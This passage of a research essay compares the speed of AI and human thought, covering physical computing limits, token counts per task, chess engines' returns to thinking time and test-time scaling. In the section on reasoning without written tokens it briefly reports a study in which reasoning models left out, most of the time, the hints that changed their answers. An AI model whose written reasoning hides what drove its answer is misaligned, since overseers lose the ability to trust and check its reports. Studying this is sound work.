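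of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times Landauer's minimum. At the minimum, the 4.8-megawatt machine would need only about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain uses.

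Landauer's limit restricts how much computation a given amount of energy can support. It has no time term, so it affects serial speed only indirectly, because heat makes it hard to build a small, fast machine.

There may be a way around Landauer's limit. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because its output doesn't always reveal its inputs, whereas a NOT gate loses none. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation with operations that lose no information. Markov describes superconducting circuits that work this way at four degrees above absolute zero and release less heat than Landauer's limit would otherwise require. But they had apparently failed to scale up and were no more practical than other low-power circuits.

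### The fastest possible step

Quantum mechanics limits speed more directly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least

*t = h ÷ (4 × E)*

to change into a clearly different state, where *h* is Planck's constant. A computer has to change state to complete a step, so this is also the shortest time a step can take. Over a long sequence of different states, the highest rate is half as fast, 2*E* ÷ *h*, or about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. A real machine may have to run slower than this. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some chance of being in every one of its possible states can never reach the limit.

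The Margolus-Levitin bound sets a minimum time per step for a single component, which limits its serial speed. For a whole computer, it limits only the total rate of operations, because the rates of separate components add up. If a designer spreads the same energy over a thousand components instead of one, each can run at only a thousandth of the speed, and the total stays the same.

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass became usable energy (*E* = *mc*²), it could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its contents would be hotter than half a billion degrees and resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Removing errors fast enough could require about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the total output of the Sun.

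Even this machine would be a poor serial computer. Each bit could change about 10 billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so most of its operations would have to happen without waiting for signals from the other side. Lloyd's figure for total computation therefore doesn't measure how fast one chain of thought could run. Compressing the laptop would make it more serial, but it would become fully serial only as a black hole about 10^−27 metres in radius, which would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds.

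Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of material stored a bit and interacted through normal electromagnetic forces, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. That is about a million times as fast as today's processor clocks and a trillion times as fast as a neuron that fires 1,000 times per second. But light travels only 0.3 micrometres in 10^−15 seconds, so each step could use information only from within that distance.

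### Steps that have to happen in order

Some computations, such as solving a hard Sudoku puzzle, take a long time even with unlimited hardware because each step depends on earlier ones. When only part of a task has to happen in order, that part still limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If it makes up a tenth of the work, unlimited processors can make the task at most ten times as fast.

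A circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, measures this kind of delay. It determines how long the circuit takes when all its gates can work in parallel. Problems count as parallel if their circuit depth grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size, and these problems form a class called NC. NC is contained in the class P, which *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines as the problems an ordinary sequential computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input size.

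Depth matters even among problems that parallelize well. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) compares circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text length to circuits whose depth grows with the square of that logarithm. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the second kind takes 16 to 20 times as long.

The best-known candidate for an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its wiring and inputs. The obvious method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to evaluate the gates in order, each one after its inputs are available. Theorists have proved that if this problem has a fast parallel solution, so does every problem in P. Most theorists think it has no such solution, but nobody has proved it.

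*Quantum precomputation* (2025) dates the question of whether P equals NC to 1981 and reports little progress on it since. Researchers expect that some problems in P need circuits whose depth, the number of layers of gates, grows like a power of the input size. The best lower bound they have proved is about three times the logarithm of the input size, or about 60 layers for an input of a million bits, and it has not been improved in over 30 years.

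Advances in 2026 seem to have left this question open, but they give some reason for caution about the expected answer. In June, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers had found a fast parallel method for pairing up two groups of people according to who is willing to date whom. Theorists had sought one since the 1980s. A problem can therefore seem hard to parallelize for decades because nobody has found the right method.

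In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that these proofs do not settle the matching question for ordinary circuits. They also don't provide an example of inherently serial work, because any efficient circuit of the kind they cover can be replaced with one whose depth grows only like the square of a logarithm.

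AI systems have also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely trusted assumption which implied that certain logic problems take exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, from 97% to 95%. Fortnow wrote in December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that the conjecture was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that P ≠ NC.

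Circuit depth also leaves out the distance between gates. Markov describes a 1988 result by Fisher that includes it. In *t* steps, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to *t*. In three-dimensional space there are at most about *t*³ of these, and each can do at most *t* steps of work, so together they can do at most about *t*⁴. A computation with *T* operations therefore needs a time that grows at least like

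*T^(1/4)* in three dimensions, or *T^(1/3)* on a flat chip

A thousand times as many operations would take at least 5.6 times as long on a three-dimensional machine and ten times as long on a flat chip, no matter how many processors it had. As matrices get larger, no physical machine can keep the time to multiply them growing only logarithmically, as it does in abstract theory.

### The million-fold claim against each limit

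The following table compares these limits with the assumed speed of human thought. The 5-gigahertz clock row uses the LessWrong debate's idealized count of 3,000 successive steps per token and assumes one step per clock cycle and no delay in the wires. The last row assumes a machine stores each bit of Llama 3 405B's 8-bit parameters in a cube one nanometre wide, which is close to the spacing of atoms. The whole model would then fit into a cube 15 micrometres wide.

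| Limit | Tokens per second | Times assumed thought |
|---|---|---|
| 200 nanoseconds per synchronization | 13,200 | 1,600 |
| Light, 2-metre machine | 200,000 | 24,000 |
| 5-gigahertz clock, 3,000 steps | 1.7 million | 200,000 |
| Light, 4.7-centimetre machine | 8.4 million | 1 million |
| Light, 15-micrometre machine | 27 billion | 3 billion |

Known technology can reach the low thousands of times the assumed speed of human thought. Taalas's HC1 already runs a small model at 2,000 times that speed, and a large model could run nearly as fast if many chips could synchronize in 200 nanoseconds, which nobody has demonstrated. Reaching 24,000 times would require removing nearly all electronic delay from a rack-sized machine. This would break no physical law, but it is well beyond current engineering.

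A speed advantage of 100,000-fold or more would probably require a new kind of hardware. With 3,000 steps per token, a million-fold advantage requires a clock of about 25 gigahertz, five times as fast as the one in the table. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern imagines chips that run at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant and would burn up at once if the cooling failed. Markov mentions quantum dots, tiny structures that can switch a trillion times per second but make it harder to communicate over a distance. A model with fewer successive steps could use a slower clock, but it would still have to perform well enough to be worth running.

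Energy use would also have to fall enormously. At Landauer's limit, a million-fold machine five centimetres wide would release 20 watts, which it could easily shed. But the 15-micrometre machine, running at 27 billion tokens per second, would release about 60 kilowatts even at that limit, enough to vaporize it almost instantly. To run at that speed, it would have to erase almost none of the information it processes.

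## How many tokens a machine needs to solve what a person solves

Low token efficiency, which means needing many tokens to reach a given result, can cancel a large advantage in token rate. A model that produces tokens 200 times as fast as a person thinks, but needs 50 times as many, finishes the task only four times as fast. If it needs 400 times as many, it takes twice as long as the person.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a definition of efficiency as the least spending a system needs to reach a target score. The same definition works for tokens. The amount is finite only if the system can reach the score, so a model that can't do a task has no token efficiency on it, however fast it writes.

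Raw token totals are hard to interpret because a model can use many tokens for different reasons. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) separates wordiness from failed reasoning and from attempts that run into a token limit. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *OckBench* that models with similar accuracy can differ fivefold in the number of tokens they use on the same problem. If two such models generated tokens at the same rate, one would take five minutes on a problem that the other finished in one minute.

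### Problems that are costly for both

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems to compare their effort. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted reasoning tokens for the models, because processing time depends on the hardware, according to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*.

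The study covered seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reused all but one and list the numbers of problems and people:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task used ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same rule to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

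For DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study, the correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 within a task, which means that human times account for about a third of the variation in token counts. (A correlation of 1 would put all the points on a straight line.) The correlation across the tasks' averages was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven points, one per task. De Varda and colleagues found similar results with five other models.

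These correlations don't mean that a token equals a fixed span of human thought. Multiplying all the token counts by 100 would leave every correlation unchanged. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of tokens and times, so the ratio of tokens to time can also change with the length of the problem. If a ten-second problem took 100 tokens and a 100-second problem took 10,000, the logarithms would still fall on a straight line, but each second of human thought would correspond to ten tokens in the first case and 100 in the second.

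In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the tokens reflect necessary work. They changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, while people took longer to add the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have learned from their training data to write more about problems that look difficult.

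Hu and Wang replied with a finer test that compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers versus three. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These results are compatible, because token counts can rise with difficulty even when the model could have answered without writing anything. In that case, the counts don't measure the least work the problem requires.

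*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) is a replication in which 120 people and seven reasoning models chose which of two explanations better fitted a short story. Unlike syllogisms, these problems have no formal structure that reveals their difficulty. The correlations were weaker, between 0.23 and 0.55 after controlling for problem length. Chance also affects the length of a single chain of thought. When Arthur averaged gpt-oss-20b's token counts over 25 samples, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

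People and models also differ in when they give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT data and found that people's successful attempts at an ARC puzzle lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Averaging over all of a model's attempts therefore tends to overstate how many tokens it needs when it succeeds.

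### Token counts on tasks with known human times

Few sources report both a token count and a human time for the same task, but competition time limits allow some comparisons. AIME, an American mathematics competition, gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compares five models on AIME problems that all of them solved. Its trillion-parameter model used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. The International Mathematical Olympiad allows 90 minutes per problem. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) reports an average of 17,578 tokens for GPT-5 on IMO-Bench, a collection of problems at about that level.

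Even simple tasks can take a model thousands of tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested models on finding the majority in a list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used between 8,000 and 9,000 tokens when the list had 101 items. A person who counts about one item per second, as Kuwamizu's participants did, would need about 100 seconds.

The table adds Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks and assumes that every model writes 50 tokens per second.

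| Task | Human minutes | Tokens | Tokens per human minute | Model's minutes | Model's speed relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Ring-Zero | 12 | 6,368 | 530 | 2.1 | 5.7 times |
| Olympiad-level problem, GPT-5 | 90 | 17,578 | 195 | 5.9 | 15 times |
| Majority of 101 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6 | 8,000 to 9,000 | 5,000 to 5,600 | 2.7 to 3 | 0.6 to 0.5 times |
| Software task, GPT-5 | 60 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1,700 to 17,000 | 33 to 333 | 1.8 to 0.18 times |

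The number of tokens per human minute varies by a factor of about 85. At the same token rate, the models range from 15 times as fast as a person to about a fifth as fast. The olympiad row probably overstates the model's speed, because contestants must write full proofs while most IMO-Bench problems require only an answer, and the average includes problems that GPT-5 got wrong. The competition times are also time limits rather than measured solving times, and many students never solve the harder problems.

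Direct timings suggest that agents do somewhat better on software than the table implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. But the human times come from skilled contractors who were new to the work, and METR thinks these times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* reports timings for another task, scoring home videos for signs of autism, in which people needed five to ten minutes per video and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about one.

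### One chain or many attempts

Some of the largest published token counts add up many attempts at each problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 ARC puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 1,024 samples per puzzle, that is 57 million tokens per puzzle and about 56,000 per sample. A run with six samples per puzzle used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, again about 56,000 per sample.

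The large run used 170 times as many tokens per puzzle as the small one but took only about ten times as long (13.8 minutes instead of 1.3), so most of the samples must have run in parallel. Even 56,000 tokens may overstate the length of a single chain. o3 would have had to generate about 700 tokens per second to write that many in 1.3 minutes, which is implausible for a leading model in 2024, so each sample may have contained several chains.

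Early software agents used similarly large numbers of tokens. One of the best systems on SWE-Bench used around eight million tokens per problem in December 2024. Writing that many one after another at 50 tokens per second would take almost two days, but an agent's total can include parallel attempts and text it read rather than wrote.

HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved, makes it possible to separate the two counts for newer models. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave each model one attempt per problem and checked the answers by computer. The last column shows each model's total tokens on the benchmark divided by the number of problems it solved.

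| Model | Tokens per successful attempt | Tokens per failed attempt | Total tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 18,400 | 39,900 | 322,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 23,100 | 836,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24,700 | 63,000 | 2.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 82,400 | 3.0 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43,500 | 59,200 | 6.7 million |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 problems, six of which nobody had solved before. A successful attempt took less than six minutes at the standard speed of 54 tokens per second, and would take 25 seconds at the Ultrafast speed of 750. Across all attempts, the model used 322,000 tokens per solved problem. This affects the cost but adds little waiting time if the operator runs all the attempts at the same time.

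There are no human times to compare with the six new solutions. The 18,400 tokens are also an average over successes only, which favours problems with short solutions and so can make the machine look faster than it is.

### Overlong reasoning

Weaker models often use more tokens than stronger ones. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares small models on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen-0.6B used 8,723 tokens per problem and solved 44%, while Qwen-4B-Instruct used 3,573 and solved 72%. On HorizonMath, wrong answers contained more exploration than right ones, and a smaller share of their tokens went to planning and checking. In Wang's reanalysis of the MIT data, failed attempts at ARC puzzles contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually", after controlling for length.

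Training can make the amount of reasoning fit the problem better. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a training method based on the idea that a problem with two independent parts should take about as much reasoning as the two parts solved separately, added together. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method cut the mismatch between these amounts by 40.5%, and results improved on all six benchmarks tested.

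There is a limit to how far developers can shorten a chain of reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* shows mathematically that for certain problems, including finding the majority in a list, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the problem. GPT-5.2's behaviour matched this. With reasoning on, its token counts grew linearly with the length of the list and its answers were almost always right, but without reasoning its accuracy fell quickly to the level of guessing as the lists got longer. On easier problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, longer inputs did not require more reasoning.

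Written reasoning also helps on harder questions than those in the MIT study. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut off models' reasoning at different points and had them answer from the part before the cut. On two sets of difficult exam questions, the models were more accurate when they were given more of the reasoning, mainly because of its content. So much of the reasoning is useful when a problem is hard enough, and the waste that Vankov and colleagues found on easy problems may be a poor guide to research.

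### From one generation to the next

Newer models need far fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting used about 5 million, less than an eighth as many. The benchmark has around 300 problems, so the number of tokens per problem fell from very roughly 140,000 to 17,000.

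The cost fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger and slower model, the time to a solution also fell by less than the token count. According to Epoch AI, models can need fewer forward passes because developers train them to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and because models seem to be getting better at reasoning within a single pass.

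A model can also become more efficient by failing less often. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used 1.8 million tokens per solved problem on HorizonMath, compared with 6.7 million for Kimi K2.6. But its attempts were only 18% shorter, so most of the improvement came from solving more problems.

Token use per task has still grown, because people give better models harder work. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. A new model may therefore finish last year's task much sooner than its predecessor did, but spend longer on the tasks people now give it.

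### Reasoning without written tokens

Token counts are a suitable measure of a model's reasoning only if the model reasons in text. An ordinary forward pass ends with a long list of numbers, which the software reduces to a single token before the next pass. The KV cache also carries over intermediate results, but each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. The last layer's result can therefore reach the first layer of the next pass only through the chosen token.

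Latent reasoning removes this restriction by feeding the list of numbers straight back into the model, so the model doesn't have to choose a single token at every step. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a list of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, though a model surely uses only a fraction of that space. Arthur cites work by Hao and colleagues (2025) in which a model reasons entirely in this way.

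Token counts are also misleading for looped models such as Huginn-3.5B, which runs a block of layers 32 times for each token. Suppose one model writes 3,200 tokens with one run of a block per token, and a looped model writes 100 tokens with 32 runs per token. Both run the block 3,200 times in sequence, so they finish at about the same time if each run takes equally long. The looped model has a much lower token rate and a much higher token efficiency, and neither figure alone shows how fast it reasons.

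Even in ordinary models, the words may matter less than the passes that produce them. Arthur describes an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens replaced written reasoning on some tasks. The model presumably used the extra passes for computation that didn't appear in the text. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarises related work by Chen and colleagues, who gave reasoning models hints and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned it less than half the time.

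### Two readings of the gap

If GPT-5 needs up to a million tokens for an hour of software work, and a person thinks only 30,000 in that hour, one explanation is that a machine's token contains less useful thought than a person's. Equally accurate models can differ fivefold in how many tokens they use, which supports this, since the longer answers must contain a lot that the problem doesn't require. People may also choose better steps, and seeing a problem in a new way can save pages of working. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports that on ambiguous tasks models tend to default to working forward one step at a time, while people more often evaluate their progress and switch strategies.

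The other explanation is that human thought includes a lot of work that is never put into words. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, people who had chosen between gambles explained how and why in a median of 27 words, or about 36 tokens. Those words probably don't describe everything their brains did to weigh the amounts and the odds. Arthur also cites evidence from people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, that logical reasoning does not depend on language. De Varda thinks the same may be true of reasoning models, whose written working often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

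Both explanations are probably partly true, but token counts can't be used to determine how much each contributes. The practical difficulty for forecasting is converting a researcher's hour into tokens, because at the rates in the table of human times, an hour could equal anywhere from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

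## What more thinking time buys: chess engines, human experts and reasoning models

A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do an hour's thinking in 36 seconds and give the same answer sooner. It could also use the whole hour to do 100 hours' worth of thinking, which may give a better answer. The most precise measurements of how much extra thinking time helps come from chess, where a program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has twice as long to think. The copy with more time wins far more often than it loses, but each further doubling helps less. Hurrying weakens strong human players surprisingly little, and reasoning models sometimes do worse when they think for longer.

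### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which give each player a number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts their results against each other, counting a draw as half a win. For a player who is *D* points ahead, the expected score per game is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

A lead of 60 Elo points gives an expected score of 59%, 100 points gives 64%, and 200 gives 76%. According to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player 400 points ahead should be ten times as likely to win as the opponent, which is an expected score of 91%.

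Chess ratings measure only differences in strength, and only among players who have faced similar opponents. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. An engine's rating of 3,500 therefore can't be reliably compared with a grandmaster's 2,800.

### Chess engines with more time

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, published the first experiment of this kind in 1982. Belle played against a copy of itself that looked one ply (one move by one player) further ahead. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports that the extra ply added 246 Elo on average at depths of three to eight plies, with no sign that the gain shrank at greater depths. A second experiment, at four to nine plies, gave 217. If each ply takes about 5.5 times as long to search as the one before,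 an extra ply requires nearly two and a half doublings of time, so Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 Elo per doubling.

Heinz argued that these matches were too short to be conclusive. Each had only 20 games, and a score of 80% over 20 games has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the true gain could easily be between 160 and 360 Elo. He estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games, and played a total of 14,650 between copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program. Searching seven plies instead of six gained 169 Elo, but searching 12 instead of 11 gained only 84. The copy that searched deeper lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but it won fewer and drew more as both copies searched further ahead.

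Later experiments varied the time directly. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller ran eight matches of 3,000 games in which one copy of the program Komodo 9.3 had twice as much time as the other. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results. The times are for a whole game, and each side also got a little extra time per move.

| Seconds per game | Elo gained | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
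| 20 against 10 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Tests of Stockfish 9 in rebel13.nl's *Experiments* show a similar decline. Doubling the time added 109 Elo when the side with more time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and between 45 and 52 when it had five minutes or more, although these longer matches had at most 200 games each. A 2014 blog post, *the new chess world champion*, puts the usual estimate at closer to 30 Elo per doubling, down from 50 ten years earlier.

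Part of the decline comes from the way Elo treats draws. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the gain per doubling falls much less if draws are excluded. Strangmüller's results show the same pattern. The copy with more time won 7.7 games for every loss in the first match and 4.3 in the last. Without draws, its advantage falls by 28%, from 355 to 254 Elo, compared with 65% when draws are included.

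Two chess players who rarely make mistakes will draw most of their games, even if one sees further ahead. *Doubling of time control* extrapolates that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, Komodo would draw every game against itself and extra time would add nothing. An unsolved research problem has no such ceiling, so the diminishing returns in chess may overstate how quickly extra thought loses its value elsewhere.

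A chess engine can gain nearly as much from extra processors as from extra time, at least with eight threads. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, reports that giving Stockfish eight times as long added 218 Elo in games of about a minute a side. Running eight threads for the normal time added 179 Elo, or 82% as much. The work divides well because different threads can explore different lines of play.

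Better software can help as much as a large speed-up. According to estimates in the same collection, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about six times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in fast games and 16 times as much in slower ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the testers gave the older version at most eight times as long, which still left it 46 Elo behind with one set of openings.

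### A hundredfold speed-up in Elo

A speed-up of 100 times amounts to 6.64 doublings. If every doubling adds 60 Elo, the total is

*60 × log₂(100) = 60 × 6.64 ≈ 400*

and the faster player scores 91% against the slower one. If the first doubling adds 60 Elo and later ones add less, 400 is an upper bound.

Strangmüller's gains shrank by an average of 14% with each doubling. If they kept shrinking at that rate after his last match, the next doubling would add 44 Elo, the one after it 38, and the whole hundredfold speed-up about 200, so the faster copy would score 76% against the slower one. Even unlimited time would add about 310 Elo. By the same figures, a copy that starts with ten seconds per game would gain much more from having 100 times as long, nearly 700 Elo.

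The same arithmetic can estimate how much more thinking time a weaker player needs to match a stronger one. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil puts the chess programs that ran on ordinary computers in 1997 at 2,400 to 2,500 Elo. Kasparov was at about 2,800. If the two scales are comparable, a program about 350 points behind him would need nearly 60 times as long per move to catch up, at 60 Elo per doubling of thinking time.

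### Training in place of thinking time

A player can also improve by learning more in advance, so that each decision needs less thought. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. During a game, the program uses the network to identify promising moves and searches ahead from them.

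On a nine-by-nine board, Jones varied the size of this search from one position to 512. Each network got stronger with more search, along an S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off. Ten times as much computation in training could make up for searching about one-fifteenth as many positions. At that rate, a network trained with 50 times as much computation plays as well as one that searches 100 times as many positions.

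Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to improve only one decision while training has to improve them all. But search uses compute at every move, whereas training is done once. More training can replace search only until the player is searching a single position, which is the minimum.

Jones noticed that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of its games. The result would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, because the player with twice as much computation would draw two-thirds of the numbers. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago. If the comparison with random numbers holds, extra computation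 mostly provides more tries, which can run in parallel.

### Human players in a hurry

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose their moves. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet recounts de Groot's best-known conclusion, that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, which would be worth about 450 Elo points at 60 points per doubling of thinking time. De Groot also found that the best players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but got to the good ones much sooner.

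Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) had two grandmasters rate moves from speed chess and from normal games. The speed chess moves seemed only slightly worse. However, the ratings for normal games didn't distinguish masters from much weaker class B players, so the ratings could easily fail to show the effect of hurrying.

Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that he performed only slightly below his normal rating, although he had far less time for each move. When Gobet added four more matches, Kasparov's median performance rating was 2,682. The middle half of the results spanned more than 200 points, so it is hard to say exactly how much strength he lost.

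Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where grandmasters had less than 30 seconds per move on average, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes per move. They used a computer program to judge the moves, and generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice.

| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
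|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without seeing the board | 7.63 |

Cutting the time to a sixth raised the number of blunders by 36%, or about 13% for each halving. If the same pattern held for longer games, grandmasters with 100 times the thinking time of a classical game would still make about 2.3 blunders per 1,000 moves. This extrapolation goes well beyond anything researchers have tested, and counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters.

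Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the move that chess players preferred at first with the one they chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones. So even an expert's first idea can usually be improved.

Records of ordinary games are harder to interpret, because players decide for themselves how long to spend on each move. In a set of more than 80,000 moves by professionals, the faster ones were better on average, but this doesn't mean that haste helps, because players move quickly when the best choice is obvious and slow down when they are unsure. Large databases of online games partly solve this problem, because some positions come up so often that researchers can compare quick and slow decisions in the same position.

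### Recognition and search

These experiments are part of a long dispute over what makes someone an expert. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that years of practice give players a large store of familiar patterns, which suggest good moves almost immediately. Dennis Holding argued instead that skill depends on search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions. The distinction matters for fast machines because a higher token rate allows more search but adds no knowledge.

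Speed chess seems to favour pattern recognition. Players' results in games with less than 5% of the normal time still accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their overall ratings. But this correlation would remain if the faster pace made everyone play much worse by a similar amount. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) also disputes the assumption that fast games leave no time to look ahead, and reports that stronger players calculate more accurately.

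If experts relied mainly on recognition, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts weak players. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested this prediction. According to *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, a discussion of the work on a forum for players of the board game Go, the stronger players' performance fell more under time pressure. One participant suggested that weak players already blunder so often that a few extra blunders matter less.

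Chabris and Hearst took their results as evidence for search, but Gobet argued that they supported recognition, because a player who depended mainly on search would play much worse with five-sixths less time to think. Without a prediction from each theory of how many blunders to expect, the 36% increase in blunders doesn't show which is right. Gobet also noted that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

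Both sides accept that experts use recognition and search together. In Gobet's computer model of a chess player, the player uses familiar patterns to find moves at every position it imagines, which makes it easier to look further ahead. The patterns also help it judge a position at a glance, which reduces the need to look ahead. With about as many stored patterns as a grandmaster, the model gets 85% of the moves it considers from patterns and the rest from general rules. In complicated positions, strong masters search far more than early studies suggested, sometimes ten times as much.

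### Longer reasoning in language models

For a reasoning model, more thinking time means a longer chain of thought. Problems vary in how long a chain they need, and some need hardly any, so accuracy on a given problem can rise steeply until the chain is long enough and then barely change.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) directly controlled how long their 32-billion-parameter model reasoned. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. This raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Forcing the model to continue more often eventually stopped helping and could send it into repetitive loops.

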